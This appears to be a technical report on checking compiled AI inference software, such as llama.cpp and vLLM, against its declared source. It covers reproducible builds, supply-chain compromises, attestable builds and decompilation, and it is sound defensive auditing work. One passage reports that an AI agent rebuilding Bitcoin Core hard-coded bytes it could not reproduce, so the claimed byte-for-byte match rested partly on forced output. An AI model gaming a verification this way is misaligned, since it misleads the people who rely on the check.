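# Decompiling shipped AI software to check it against its published source

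## What it means for an AI binary to match its source

Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and a compiler usually translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. Most users receive only the compiled file, or binary. If the developer also publishes the source, the two should correspond. To check, an outsider can work from the binary back towards the source, which is called reverse engineering. The main tool for this is the decompiler, which turns machine code into source-like code.

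AI models run inside ordinary software, much of it open source. A developer may publish the code of an inference program (a program that runs a trained model to produce answers) and ship a compiled version of it. Users who trust the program because its code is public are trusting that the shipped version was compiled from that code. In this report, the *declared source* is the code, dependencies and build instructions from which the developer claims to have made the binary. The *shipped binary* is the compiled file that the developer distributes or runs, and that the auditor examines. If the developer runs it on a remote server, the auditor also has to establish that the server is running the same file.

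### The parts of an inference system

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Given a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program around it picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set by training, and everything else is code.

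llama.cpp, an open-source engine written mostly in C++, shows the layers. Users can download pre-built binaries or compile the program themselves, according to llama.cpp's *README.md*, and either way they supply the model separately. The core is a library, with a set of tools on top that includes a server for answering requests over a network. It is not small. The copy that the Linux distribution Debian archives, along with llama.cpp's *build.md*, the project's build guide, holds about 354,000 lines of C++ and 51,000 of C.

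The serving program relies on routines for matrix arithmetic, which take up most of the computing time. Whoever builds llama.cpp chooses whether it uses its own CPU routines or a separate library, such as the open-source OpenBLAS or Intel's closed-source oneMKL. On an NVIDIA GPU, kernels do the arithmetic. These are functions that run on the GPU across many threads. llama.cpp has its own kernels for multiplying matrices in compressed models, but it can also use cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library.

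NVIDIA does not publish the source of cuBLAS. *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists it with cuDNN and TensorRT among the vendor libraries that ship only as compiled GPU code. In a release for Windows on ARM processors, llama.cpp's developers put their own files in one package and three NVIDIA libraries, two of them parts of cuBLAS, in another. Decompiling those libraries is not a simple substitute for reading their source, because NVIDIA's licence for the CUDA development kit (2020) forbade users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any portion of it.

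vLLM, another open engine, is harder to pin down. It is a Python library, and its Python files arrive as readable text, but the package also contains compiled C++ and CUDA code and needs a matching build of PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath. Red Hat (2026) compared the arrangement to an iceberg, with one install command at the surface and, below it, separate PyTorch builds for each make of accelerator, kernels translated from NVIDIA's platform to AMD's, and modified copies of third-party attention code.

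Some of vLLM's machine code does not exist until the program starts. By default, vLLM passes the model through torch.compile, PyTorch's just-in-time compiler, which generates kernels at the first start and saves them in a cache directory, as Govedič, Zou and colleagues explain in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*. Later starts read the cache, and an operator can copy it to other machines with the same environment. The auditor has no shipped file to compare for this code, and can only examine the generator or the cache on a particular machine.

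| Part | Example | What users receive | Published source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | a model file for llama.cpp | numbers, not code | none to compile |
| Serving program | llama.cpp's server | machine code | yes |
| CPU library | OpenBLAS, oneMKL | machine code | OpenBLAS yes, oneMKL no |
| GPU kernels | llama.cpp's own kernels | machine code, sometimes finished on the user's machine | yes |
| Vendor library | cuBLAS | machine code | no |
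| Run-time code | kernels from torch.compile | nothing until the first start | the generator only |

These parts can be in separate files. Debian, for example, packages llama.cpp separately from ggml, the library that does its arithmetic, so an auditor who checks only the file named after the program has not checked the arithmetic.

### A small example

One short piece of code will serve as the test case throughout. Before it picks a token, an inference program usually applies a temperature: it divides every score by a number *t*, then turns each score *s* into a probability proportional to *e*^*s*. A low *t* widens the gaps between scores and makes the output more predictable, while a high *t* narrows them and, as Mistral AI's *Temperature* has it, makes the output more diverse and creative. Suppose the declared source, in C, is this:

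```c
float scale(float x, float t) {
    if (t > 0.0f) return x / t;
    return x;
}

void apply_temperature(float *scores, int n, float t) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        scores[i] = scale(scores[i], t);
}
```

The function `scale` returns *x*/*t* if *t* is above 0 and *x* otherwise, and `apply_temperature` calls it on each of *n* token scores. Now suppose the developer compiled the shipped binary from a version in which `apply_temperature` has one more line at the end:

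```c
    if (n > 31000) scores[31000] += 0.5f;
```

Token 31,000 gets an extra 0.5 after the scaling, which multiplies its odds of selection by *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. A 1% chance becomes about 1.6%, and a 20% chance becomes about 29%. If token 31,000 were part of a brand name, the brand would turn up more often than the model's scores warrant, but no single answer would look wrong.

Real engines contain similar code. The corresponding function in llama.cpp's *llama-sampler.cpp* also divides each score by the temperature, but when the temperature is 0 or below, it keeps only the highest score and sets the rest to minus infinity. vLLM has a function named `apply_temperature`, which replaces temperatures below 0.00001 with 1 to avoid dividing by zero. vLLM also implements the step separately as a GPU kernel, so an auditor would have to find both.

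vLLM's sampling sequence has an earlier "logit bias" step, meant to adjust the scores of particular tokens at a user's request. An instruction that adds 0.5 to a token's score is therefore not by itself evidence of tampering. The test is whether the declared source contains the same addition, in the same place and under the same conditions.

### From source to binary

A C compiler compiles each source file separately into an object file. The object file holds the machine code of each function and a symbol table, which lists the names of functions and variables and their positions in the file. A linker then joins the object files and connects each call to the function it refers to. If the linker copies a library's code into the finished file, the link is static. If it leaves a reference for the operating system to resolve when the program starts, the link is dynamic, and the library can change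 while the main file stays the same. llama.cpp's build guide gives one setting that switches between the two.

With the compiler's default settings the example comes through almost intact. There is one stretch of instructions for `scale` and another for `apply_temperature`, each with its symbol, and a loop that calls `scale` *n* times. The developer can also ask for debug information, records that link machine instructions to source lines, names and types. With those, an auditor could read off that a given division comes from the second line of `scale`. Developers commonly remove both kinds of record before release, which leaves a stripped binary: instructions at numbered addresses, with nothing to indicate that any of them concern temperature. (A dynamic library does keep the names of the functions that it offers to other programs, since the operating system needs them.)

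The optimisation level matters more. This compiler setting controls how far the compiler rewrites code for speed, from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive). At O3 a compiler will probably replace the call to `scale` with the body of the function, which is called function inlining. It may then test whether *t* is above 0 once rather than *n* times, and divide several scores with a single instruction. The compiled code still computes what the programmer asked for, but no part of it corresponds neatly to `scale`. Auditors of AI software should expect code like this. For example, users who follow llama.cpp's guide make a "Release" build, for which the build tool, CMake, sets O3 when using the common compilers GCC and Clang.

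GPU code goes through an additional stage. The compiler turns CUDA source into PTX, NVIDIA's documented intermediate instruction set, and then into SASS, the largely undocumented machine code that the GPU executes.

All these choices shape the binary, so the code alone is not enough to recreate it, and the declared source therefore includes the build instructions. Open projects often publish them. llama.cpp's *release.yml* is the script that builds the project's releases, and it sets details such as the operating system for each build, which is Ubuntu 22.04 for the ordinary Linux CPU version. vLLM (2026) builds in stages, starting with the CUDA tools, then the compiled package, then a runtime image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. From the runtime image, vLLM makes one image for users by adding the serving entry point and another for automatic tests by adding test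 dependencies. The tested image therefore shares most of its contents with the shipped one but is not identical to it.

### Three grades of match

Under the strictest standard, the auditor compiles the declared source and must get the shipped file, byte for byte. This requires a reproducible build, one that produces the same bytes whenever anyone compiles the same source with the same build instructions. If the files match, nobody has to read machine code, though a faulty or malicious compiler could still give the developer and the auditor the same bad binary. A mismatch proves much less, because a different timestamp or folder name inside the file is enough to cause one. Identical bytes also don't guarantee identical output on every machine. For example, with Arm's KleidiAI routines switched on, llama.cpp checks which features the processor has and chooses its kernels to suit, so the same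 file can run different code on two machines.

Two programs are semantically equivalent if they give the same result on every valid input, even if their bytes differ. The example compiled at O0 should be equivalent to the same source compiled at O3. The altered version is not equivalent to the original, because their results differ on any ordinary list of more than 31,000 scores. A different result on at least one valid input is called a divergence, and an auditor must show that there are none to establish equivalence.

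The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as the same result. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) presents a tool that compares GPU kernels as algebraic formulas in exact arithmetic. The tool treats two kernels that add the same numbers in a different order as equivalent, even though rounding on a real GPU may give them different final digits. This standard is weaker than requiring identical digits, but it seems the sensible choice for an audit aimed at hidden behaviour.

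Agreement on tested inputs is the least demanding grade and the easiest to obtain. In differential testing, the auditor runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results, treating differences within some tolerance as rounding error. Whether this reveals a difference between the programs depends on the inputs. The altered `apply_temperature` would pass a thousand tests on random lists of 1,000 scores, because a list that short has no token 31,000. One test on a full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would expose it, as long as the test compared every score and the tolerance was well below 0.5.

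In practice, a kernel can pass tests against its reference without being equivalent to it. Across 2,408 production kernels from 41 code repositories, Vu and Tan found 82 bugs, even though nearly every kernel in the field ships with differential tests. By their count, even an ideal differential tester could have detected only 47 of them. One kernel differs from its reference only where an input exactly equals a threshold, 0.5 by default, which random inputs almost never do. Another adds a small constant where it should subtract it, and the resulting error is smaller than the tolerance that tests must allow for correct kernels. These bugs were accidental, but someone who wants a change to survive testing can choose its trigger deliberately, so 47 in 82 if anything overstates how well testing would do against an adversary.

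### Why a binary and its source may differ

The most common explanation for a mismatch is probably an undeclared build option or version. With llama.cpp, for example, two people can compile the same code in good faith and get programs that behave differently. By default, its GPU build is tailored to the hardware of the machine that compiles it. If that machine lacks the OpenSSL development files, the build still succeeds, but the program can't make encrypted connections. Another option forces the use of cuBLAS instead of llama.cpp's own kernels for compressed models, which may cause numerical overflows on most hardware, according to the build guide.

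A program's Python code and compiled code can also come from different versions. A developer who changes only vLLM's Python code can skip compilation and reuse the compiled parts of an earlier build. According to vLLM's installation guide, *GPU*, the installer looks back up to 20 commits (saved versions of the code) for one with a finished build. It stops if the C++ or CUDA sources have changed in between, but the guide describes this as "not a guarantee of binary compatibility".

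A compromised build or release is more serious. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions stayed up for about 40 minutes and contained code to steal passwords, cloud credentials and encryption keys. None of this code was in the public repository, so reading the source would not have revealed it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, traces the upload to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner.

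LiteLLM's developers then checked earlier releases against their source, as an auditor of binaries hopes to do on a larger scale. They compared 20 Python packages and 20 container images with the corresponding commits in the repository and reported that all of them matched. They could do this fairly directly because LiteLLM is mostly Python, which ships as text. If the attackers had hidden their code in a compiled library, the repository would have had no corresponding file to compare it with.

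The remaining possibility is that the developer deliberately publishes one program and ships another. The example is meant to illustrate this, but an auditor couldn't tell that from its machine code alone. The added 0.5 could also be left over from an experiment that somebody forgot to switch off, or an intruder could have put it there. An auditor can test the innocent explanation by finding the build option responsible, setting it, recompiling and checking whether the difference disappears. Telling an intruder from a dishonest developer requires other evidence, such as build logs and access records. In the LiteLLM case, the stolen token pointed to outsiders.

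Even a perfect match at the strictest grade verifies only the code, not what the weights have learned, since the same llama.cpp binary will run any compatible model file. Some models add a fixed number to each token's score in their last layer. In such a model, raising the number for token 31,000 by 0.5 and using the unaltered version of `apply_temperature` at a temperature of 1 gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding, as running the original weights through the altered binary.

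## Rebuilding the declared source and comparing the files

An auditor who has the declared source should compile it before trying to decompile anything. If the compiler can be trusted, a byte-for-byte match with the shipped file shows that every function in that file corresponds to the source, including functions nobody would have thought to examine. If the files don't match, the auditor has used little more than computing time and still has a useful reference copy.

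### The procedure

The auditor first has to find the right commit, and a version number does not always identify one. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, ran two automatic rebuilding tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, on popular PyPI packages. The tools chose different commits for version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package. Macaron used the commit that triggered the release, which it found in a signed record of the original build, but a later commit in the same release process changed the version number. Macaron's build therefore produced version 1.5.1, although it finished without an error.

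The next step is to rebuild the source with the same compiler version, flags and library versions as the shipped build. Flags can change a program's results as well as its bytes. According to NVIDIA's manual for nvcc, its CUDA compiler, the option `--use_fast_math` replaces correctly rounded single-precision division with a faster approximation. With that option, a GPU version of `scale` could return slightly different numbers even though its source is unchanged.

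The auditor then builds the program on a machine that the developer doesn't control and removes any digital signatures from both the shipped file and the rebuilt one. Only the developer has the private key, so even a faithful rebuild can't reproduce an embedded signature. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification* gives an example from laptop firmware. The official file and a local build have different hashes, but a tool called romscope unpacks both and finds differences only in the regions used for checking signatures. An auditor who excludes such a region should check that it can't hold code.

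The last step is to hash the two files and compare the hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing one byte gives a completely different fingerprint. Someone with both files could compare them directly, but hashes let people who rebuild the same program in different places check their results against each other by publishing a line of text.

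If the hashes differ, a tool such as diffoscope can unpack both files and list the differences. The number of differences is a poor guide to their importance. In the running example, the extra line in `apply_temperature` adds a few instructions, which probably move later functions to new addresses and change calls elsewhere in the file. Harmless edits can have the same effect. Dasharo compared two firmware builds whose sources differed only in the version number, and found changed memory offsets and relocated blocks of code as well as the new version string.

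### Why honest builds differ

*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes of differences between builds of ordinary software, including timestamps, folder names, file order and random identifiers. AI packages have these problems too, plus others that arise mostly because their builds adapt to the hardware.

| Cause | What differs | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
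| Build time | a date inside the program | a fixed date for all build tools |
| Folder names | source paths in messages and debug information | the same folder for every build |
| File order | the order in which the build processes files | a sorted list |
| Archive metadata | owners and timestamps of packaged files | fixed values |
| Random identifiers | symbol names | a fixed seed |
| Processor of the build machine | the instructions that the compiler may use | a named target processor |
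| Speed tests during compilation | the choice of GPU kernels | a saved record of the choices |

llama.cpp used to fail on the processor. By default its build passed the compiler an option, `-march=native`, that permits every instruction the build machine supports. A developer working on reproducible builds for the Linux distribution openSUSE found that different machines therefore produced different binaries. The fix, bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, makes the build drop this option if somebody has set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that distributions already use to give build tools a fixed date. llama.cpp's maintainer merged it in January 2025.

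Compiling the same CUDA code twice can produce different files, even on one machine. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a user of CUDA 12.6 describes compiling a four-line file twice and getting two different hashes. The file declared one variable in an anonymous namespace, a C++ construct that keeps a name private to its file, and nvcc gave the variable a different internal name each time. The nvcc option `--frandom-seed` replaces the random numbers in such names with a chosen seed, which the manual says can give identical PTX and object files. Users have to assign a different seed to each file, so an auditor also needs the developer's seeds. If the developer never set any, the auditor can only match up the names and compare everything else.

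Some compilers also run speed tests. XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, times alternative ways of doing an operation on the available GPU and keeps the fastest, a process called autotuning. Small variations in timing can change the choice. OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, suggests either turning autotuning off or saving the choices to a cache and making compilation stop if one is missing. A developer who uses a cache and wants others to be able to rebuild the program should publish it, because it is effectively part of the build instructions.

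### A match across two toolchains

The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main program for running a Bitcoin node, compile releases with Guix, which builds software in a controlled environment from pinned versions of every tool and library. Anyone can repeat the build and compare hashes. In *Matching Hashes*, 0xB10C (2026) attempted the harder task of producing the same file with Nix. Nix works on similar principles, but its maintainers assemble their compilers and libraries separately, with different patches. In May 2026, the Nix build of `bitcoind`, the node program in version 31.0, had the same SHA-256 hash as the official file for 64-bit Linux.

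Repeating the build inside Guix shows that the release came from the published source and Guix's tools. If somebody had tampered with those tools, everyone who repeated the build would get the same bad file. A match from a second set of tools makes such tampering much less likely.

This match is weaker than it first appears, though. An AI agent did most of the work with access to the official build's log and intermediate files, and 0xB10C had not reviewed its 80 or so commits. Where the agent could not get Nix's tools to produce the right bytes, it hard-coded them. The known cases are a few bytes in the C library's identification notes and a checksum for debug information. Neither place normally holds instructions, but a build recipe that can overwrite bytes could reproduce any file, including a malicious one, so an auditor would have to read the recipe before relying on the match. The result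 also covers only one program, and 0xB10C left the others in the release, such as `bitcoin-cli`, for somebody else.

### How reproducible AI packages are

The CPU version of llama.cpp seems close to building reproducibly. In September 2025, Lamb (2025) reported in *Bug#1113813* that Debian's package for it did not build reproducibly, and the difference shown was in a manual page. The page for the benchmarking tool `llama-bench` gave the default number of threads, which the build had taken from the machine it ran on, so one copy had 16 and the other 12. The changelog from Debian (2026) lists a patch, but it did not fully fix the problem. Debian's *Processed* (2026), a bug-tracker notice, shows that the bug was open again in January, and Reinholdtsen (2026) pointed to the same manual page in *Bug#1113813*. An auditor can safely ignore the manual page and avoid the problem by comparing the program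 files separately. However, these tests concern Debian's own package, and most people who download llama.cpp from its developers get different files.

Heavily optimised arithmetic does not by itself prevent a matching rebuild. Reproducible Builds, the project that runs Debian's test, reports that XNNPACK, a library of neural-network routines for CPUs, passed in September 2025.

Python packages do worse. Dietrich and White started with 12,180 releases and excluded 1,731 that contained compiled components, because neither of their tools builds those. Of the remaining 10,449, macaron produced a package for 68.0% and oss-rebuild for 56.5%. Only 15.4% of macaron's packages and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were byte-identical to the published file, or roughly one in ten of the releases each tool attempted. The failures include LiteLLM 1.83.13, which oss-rebuild could not rebuild because it did not support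 the packaging tool that LiteLLM uses.

Most of the mismatches were trivial. A wheel, the usual format for a Python package, records which tool made it and lists the hashes of its own files, so a new version of that tool changes at least two entries. Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, that discards such differences according to explicit rules. Among rebuilds whose Python source matched the published package, it accepted 60.2% of macaron's and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's as equivalent. This is a sensible compromise for code that ships as text, but it relies on the rules never discarding anything that affects behaviour, which Dietrich and White checked by reviewing the rules by hand.

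PyTorch and vLLM are in the group the study set aside, and nobody appears to have published a byte-for-byte rebuild of either project's CUDA wheels. According to vLLM's page on nightly builds, its build system compiles each wheel in a container and stores it under the commit hash, so an auditor can easily identify the source. The auditor would still need the same container image, the matching PyTorch build and a way to handle the random names nvcc generates. Without the developers' help, an exact match seems unlikely at present.

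Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are parts of a processor that isolate a program from the rest of the machine and can report a signed hash of it. Users learn little from the hash unless they can connect it to source code. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 deployments of TEE software and found that 88 lacked source code with build instructions, an official hash or binary to compare against, or both. They compiled 25 of the other 27 and reproduced the hash for ten, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished information. They did not reproduce the hash for the remaining 91% of deployments. One of the 12 developers they interviewed described reproducibility as a priority.

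So a failed rebuild is the normal result, and on its own it is hardly evidence of tampering.

### Releases that differed from their repositories

Sometimes the files differ because an attacker has added malicious code. Ultralytics publishes YOLO, a popular family of computer-vision models, through a Python package. In December 2024, attackers compromised the automated workflows that built and published the package, and later obtained its PyPI access token, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). Four releases contained the attackers' code, which downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software when a user loaded a YOLO model. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) confirms that the code was in the files on PyPI but not in the public repository.

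The maintainers released version 8.3.42 on December 5 as a safe replacement, but the security company ReversingLabs reported that they had not located the compromise and that the new version contained the same malicious code. They released a clean version later that day, but two more malicious versions appeared on December 7. The maintainers had in effect rebuilt their source in a compromised environment, and an auditor who did the same might have obtained a perfect match with the malicious release. A rebuild on an independent machine would have produced a mismatch, but someone would have had to investigate it to find the extra code. At the rates Dietrich and White found, most mismatches on PyPI do not indicate tampering.

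The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, relied on another gap, the one between a project's repository and its source archive. Maintainers of such projects often generate some build files by hand and add them to the archive they send to Linux distributions. In 2024 investigators found that one of these files in an XZ archive was malicious and was not in the repository (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, *Attestable Builds*, 2025). Rebuilding from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Only a build from the repository could have shown a difference, so an auditor who receives both should compare them before compiling either.

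### Evidence from the original build

Repeating a build is difficult because everything has to be the same the second time. Two newer methods avoid repeating the build by having the developer produce evidence during the original one. An auditor cannot add this evidence to a binary that already exists.

Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds, which run inside a trusted execution environment. The environment starts from a publicly available machine image that includes the compilers. Before any of the project's own code runs, a small control program records a hash of the source and build instructions. The build then runs in a sandbox, so a malicious build script can't reach the recorded hash. When the build finishes, the hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the machine image, the source and the finished file, and the system publishes the statement in a log that nobody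 can edit without being detected. A user can check the signature and the log entry in almost no time.

The build can contain timestamps and random names because nobody has to repeat it. The test set included five packages that Debian had not yet managed to make reproducible, the Linux kernel, and the Clang compiler. Building nine small projects and two large ones took 1 hour 22 minutes in an ordinary sandbox and 1 hour 34 minutes in the protected one, an increase of 14%. With a hardened sandbox, the increase was 62%. Starting the environment added about 42 seconds per build.

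This overhead is low enough for routine use, but users have to trust the hardware vendor (Amazon, for the prototype), and researchers have broken the protections of some competing TEEs. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build on hardware from several vendors, so that only one of them has to be sound. CUDA code could probably be built this way, since nvcc compiles without a GPU. Autotuning does need a GPU, which Amazon's environments cannot access directly.

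In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) replace trust in hardware with a mathematical proof. They run the compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that records every instruction, register change and memory access. The machine encodes this record as a system of polynomial equations that has a solution only if each step followed the processor's rules. It then produces a compact proof that a solution exists. The proof is tied to the hash of the source, the identity of the compiler and the output, so verification fails if any of them is changed. In tests on code from two cryptographic libraries, verification caught every attempt to swap the compiler, edit the source, alter the output or reuse an old proof.

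On 200 randomly generated C programs, ordinary compilation took a median of 0.0092 seconds and compilation with a proof took 78.91 seconds, about 8,600 times as long. At that ratio, a one-hour build would take nearly a year. Checking a proof took a median of 49.88 seconds, so an auditor with the same source and compiler could have recompiled the typical test program more than 5,000 times in that time. Verification time hardly grows with program size, so checking a proof could be faster than recompiling for builds that take much longer than a minute, if generating proofs for them became practical.

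It would also need considerably more work to handle an inference engine. Ron and Monperrus used ChibiCC, a small teaching compiler that supports much of C but not C++, and llama.cpp is mostly C++. They compiled single files to assembly code, the textual form of machine instructions, and the proof does not cover assembling those files and linking them into a program.

### A compiler that adds code of its own

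All of these methods can show that a particular compiler turned particular source into a particular file, but none shows that the compiler did only what its own source specifies. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this problem famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, although Hugenroth and colleagues trace the idea to a 1974 US Air Force report.

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles a function called `apply_temperature`, it adds instructions that raise the score of token 31,000. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this rule, so the attacker adds a second one that inserts both rules whenever the compiler compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both rules from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the altered binary produces another altered binary. No source code contains the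 instructions for token 31,000, and an auditor who rebuilds the inference program with this compiler gets an exact match with the shipped file.

David Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the first. Call the suspect compiler binary *A*, its published source *s*, and the second compiler *T*. The auditor first confirms that *A*, given *s*, reproduces itself. The test then takes two compilations:

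1. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B*. Its bytes will differ from *A*'s, because *T* generates different instructions, but if *T* is honest then *B* does what *s* specifies.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, to get *C*.

If *A* is honest, *A* and *B* are two versions of the same program and must give the same output for the same input. Compiling *s* with *A* gives *A*, and compiling *s* with *B* gives *C*, so *A* and *C* should be identical. If *A* contains Thompson's trick, *C* lacks it and the files differ. This test requires the compiler's output to depend only on its input, so here too the harmless causes of variation must be removed first.

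Hugenroth and colleagues object that this leaves open where to get a trusted compiler and a trustworthy machine to run it on. The objection is fair, but *T* can be slow and have bugs, provided that it compiles *s* correctly and does not contain the same trick. To defeat this check, an attacker would have to anticipate which compiler the auditor will pick. The Bootstrappable Builds project aims instead to build a compiler up from a very small program that people can inspect in full.

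This is feasible for the CPU side of an AI program, because the source of GCC and Clang is public. On the GPU side, NVIDIA distributes ptxas, the tool that turns PTX into SASS, only as a binary, so there is no source *s* to compile. An auditor who rebuilds a CUDA kernel therefore has to trust ptxas for the last step or examine the SASS itself.

### What remains for decompilation

In most audits, therefore, the files will differ and the auditor will have to find out why. The failed rebuild is very useful here because the auditor can compile a second copy with debug information, which gives the name and source lines of every function, and use it to identify functions in the shipped binary. Many functions should match once the auditor allows for shifted addresses, so only the rest need a decompiler. In the running example, that might be a single function with an unexplained comparison to 31,000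 and an addition of 0.5.

The work is much harder if the developer withholds part of the toolchain, such as an in-house compiler or a modified library. The auditor can try to infer the compiler and its settings from traces in the binary and build with the nearest public equivalent, but then nearly every function may differ even if the declared source is the real one. For a closed library such as cuBLAS, the auditor has no source to rebuild and can only examine the machine code.

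## How a decompiler recovers code and what it cannot recover

The functions that still differ after a rebuild exist only as machine code, and the usual way to read them is to decompile them. Decompilers still follow a plan Cifuentes set out in a 1994 doctoral thesis. A front end deals with the particular processor, a middle stage analyses the program in a processor-independent form, and a back end writes the result in a language such as C. Machine learning has not replaced this plan. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, classified 394 studies and found that 277 relied on classical methods.

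### From bytes to C

At O0, the GCC compiler turns the function `scale` into roughly these instructions for an ordinary 64-bit Intel or AMD processor:

```
401136  push   rbp
401137  mov    rbp, rsp
40113a  movss  [rbp-4], xmm0
40113f  movss  [rbp-8], xmm1
401144  movss  xmm0, [rbp-8]
401149  pxor   xmm1, xmm1
40114d  comiss xmm0, xmm1
401150  jbe    40115e
401152  movss  xmm0, [rbp-4]
401157  divss  xmm0, [rbp-8]
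40115c  jmp    401163
40115e  movss  xmm0, [rbp-4]
401163  pop    rbp
401164  ret
```

The left column gives each instruction's address. When the function starts, *x* and *t* are in `xmm0` and `xmm1`, which are registers (storage slots inside the processor). The code copies both to the stack, an area of memory for temporary values, then loads *t* back and compares it with zero. If *t* is not above zero, `jbe` jumps to 40115e, where the code loads *x* unchanged. Otherwise, `divss` divides *x* by *t*.

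A decompiler starts by loading the file. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, the loader parses the file format and works out which sections hold code and which hold data. The decompiler needs the data as well as the code because, in the altered `apply_temperature` for example, GCC puts the constant 0.5 in a data section and the instruction contains only the constant's address.

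Disassembly then turns bytes into instructions. The division at 401157 is encoded as F3 0F 5E 45 F8. A disassembler that started one byte late would still find a valid instruction, but one that divides four numbers at once. To stay aligned, Ghidra's *Decompiler Analysis Engine* starts at a function's entry point and follows every jump, keeping a list of addresses still to visit. Ghidra is an open-source decompiler developed mainly by the US National Security Agency. In a stripped binary, it must also find where each function begins.

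The next stage, lifting, rewrites each instruction in an intermediate language, so that later stages do not depend on the processor. Ghidra uses one named p-code, which treats registers and memory alike as locations in address spaces, according to Ghidra's *Decompiler Concepts*. In simplified notation, the division becomes three steps:

```
a    = rbp - 8
m    = the 4-byte value in memory at a
xmm0 = xmm0 / m
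```

Lifting also makes side effects explicit. For example, `comiss` writes its result to one-bit processor flags and `jbe` tests two of them, though the flags don't appear in either instruction. Of the 61 studies of lifting that Shimane and colleagues counted, 58 used classical methods, probably because the processor's manual already defines what each instruction does.

Control-flow analysis splits the lifted code into basic blocks, stretches that run from start to end without a jump, and connects them in a graph. `scale` has four: the test, the division, the branch that leaves *x* alone, and the exit. Data-flow analysis then follows values through the graph. It gives every value its own name and assigns each name only once, a notation known as static single assignment. After simplification little remains:

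```
if t1 > 0:  r1 = x1 / t1
else:       r2 = x1
r3 = r1 or r2, depending on the path
return r3
```

The flags and the stack reads and writes are gone. Ghidra reaches this point by repeatedly applying a long list of rewriting rules. It also removes branches that its analysis finds unreachable, so an auditor should not assume that the recovered code accounts for every instruction in the file. *Benchmarking Binary Type Inference Techniques in Decompilers* (Soni, Dutcher et al., 2025) describes a case in the Unix utility `test`, where the program writes a value to the stack and immediately reads it back. Binary Ninja, a commercial decompiler, showed the write in its intermediate code but not in its final output.

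Structuring turns the graph into `if` statements and loops. In `apply_temperature`, a backward jump becomes a `for` loop. Where the graph fits no such pattern, the decompiler can fall back on `goto`, a bare jump. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes two responses to this. The decompiler DREAM tries to remove the jumps by restructuring the code, while the later SAILR looks for jumps that the compiler introduced and undoes the optimisations that produced them. SAILR's approach seems better suited to an audit, because a `goto` that the programmer wrote is more likely to survive.

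Even reversing a comparison can change the result. Suppose a decompiler replaced "if *t* > 0, divide; otherwise return *x*" with "if *t* <= 0, return *x*; otherwise divide". The two versions differ only when *t* is NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number". Both comparisons are then false, so the original returns *x* and the replacement divides.

### Recovering types

Machine code has no declarations, so the decompiler infers types from how instructions use each value. `divss` works on single-precision numbers, so *x* and *t* must be `float`. The loop in `apply_temperature` compares *n* using a jump meant for signed integers, which suggests `int`. The type of the `scores` argument is harder to infer, because a pointer (a memory address) looks the same in machine code as an integer of the same size until some instruction uses it as an address.

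Soni and colleagues measured how often decompilers recover the correct types of variables. They compiled C programs with debug information, stripped it out, and compared the types the decompilers gave to stack variables with the originals. At O0, the commercial decompiler Hex-Rays found and correctly typed 35.7% of the variables, the open-source tool angr 29.4% and Ghidra 21.6%. Hex-Rays scored low partly because it missed nearly half of the variables altogether. It did worse on pointers than on variables overall, recognising 27.6% of them as pointers and identifying what 19.2% pointed to.

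These scores also don't penalize a tool for confusing `signed` and `unsigned`, because Soni and colleagues deleted both words before comparing types.

### The recovered code

In the last stage the decompiler invents names, adds type conversions to make the C legal, and prints the result. For `scale`, output in Ghidra's style would look something like this:

```c
float FUN_00401136(float param_1, float param_2)
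{
  if (0.0 < param_2) {
    param_1 = param_1 / param_2;
  }
  return param_1;
}
```

The declared source has two `return` statements and this has one, but the behaviour is the same. The altered `apply_temperature` takes more work to read:

```c
void FUN_00401165(float param_1, long param_2, int param_3)
{
  float fVar1;
  int local_c;

  for (local_c = 0; local_c < param_3; local_c = local_c + 1) {
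    fVar1 = FUN_00401136(*(float *)(param_2 + (long)local_c * 4), param_1);
    *(float *)(param_2 + (long)local_c * 4) = fVar1;
  }
  if (0x7918 < param_3) {
    *(float *)(param_2 + 0x1e460) = *(float *)(param_2 + 0x1e460) + 0.5;
  }
  return;
}
```

The extra line is there, but an auditor who searched for "31000" would not find it. The number appears once in hexadecimal, as 0x7918, and once as 0x1e460 (124,000), which is the token's position multiplied by the four bytes each score occupies.

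The temperature has also moved from the last parameter to the first. On 64-bit Linux, callers pass integers and pointers in one set of registers and floating-point numbers in another, so the decompiler cannot determine from the registers whether *t* came before or after `scores` and has to pick an order.

### What compilation discards

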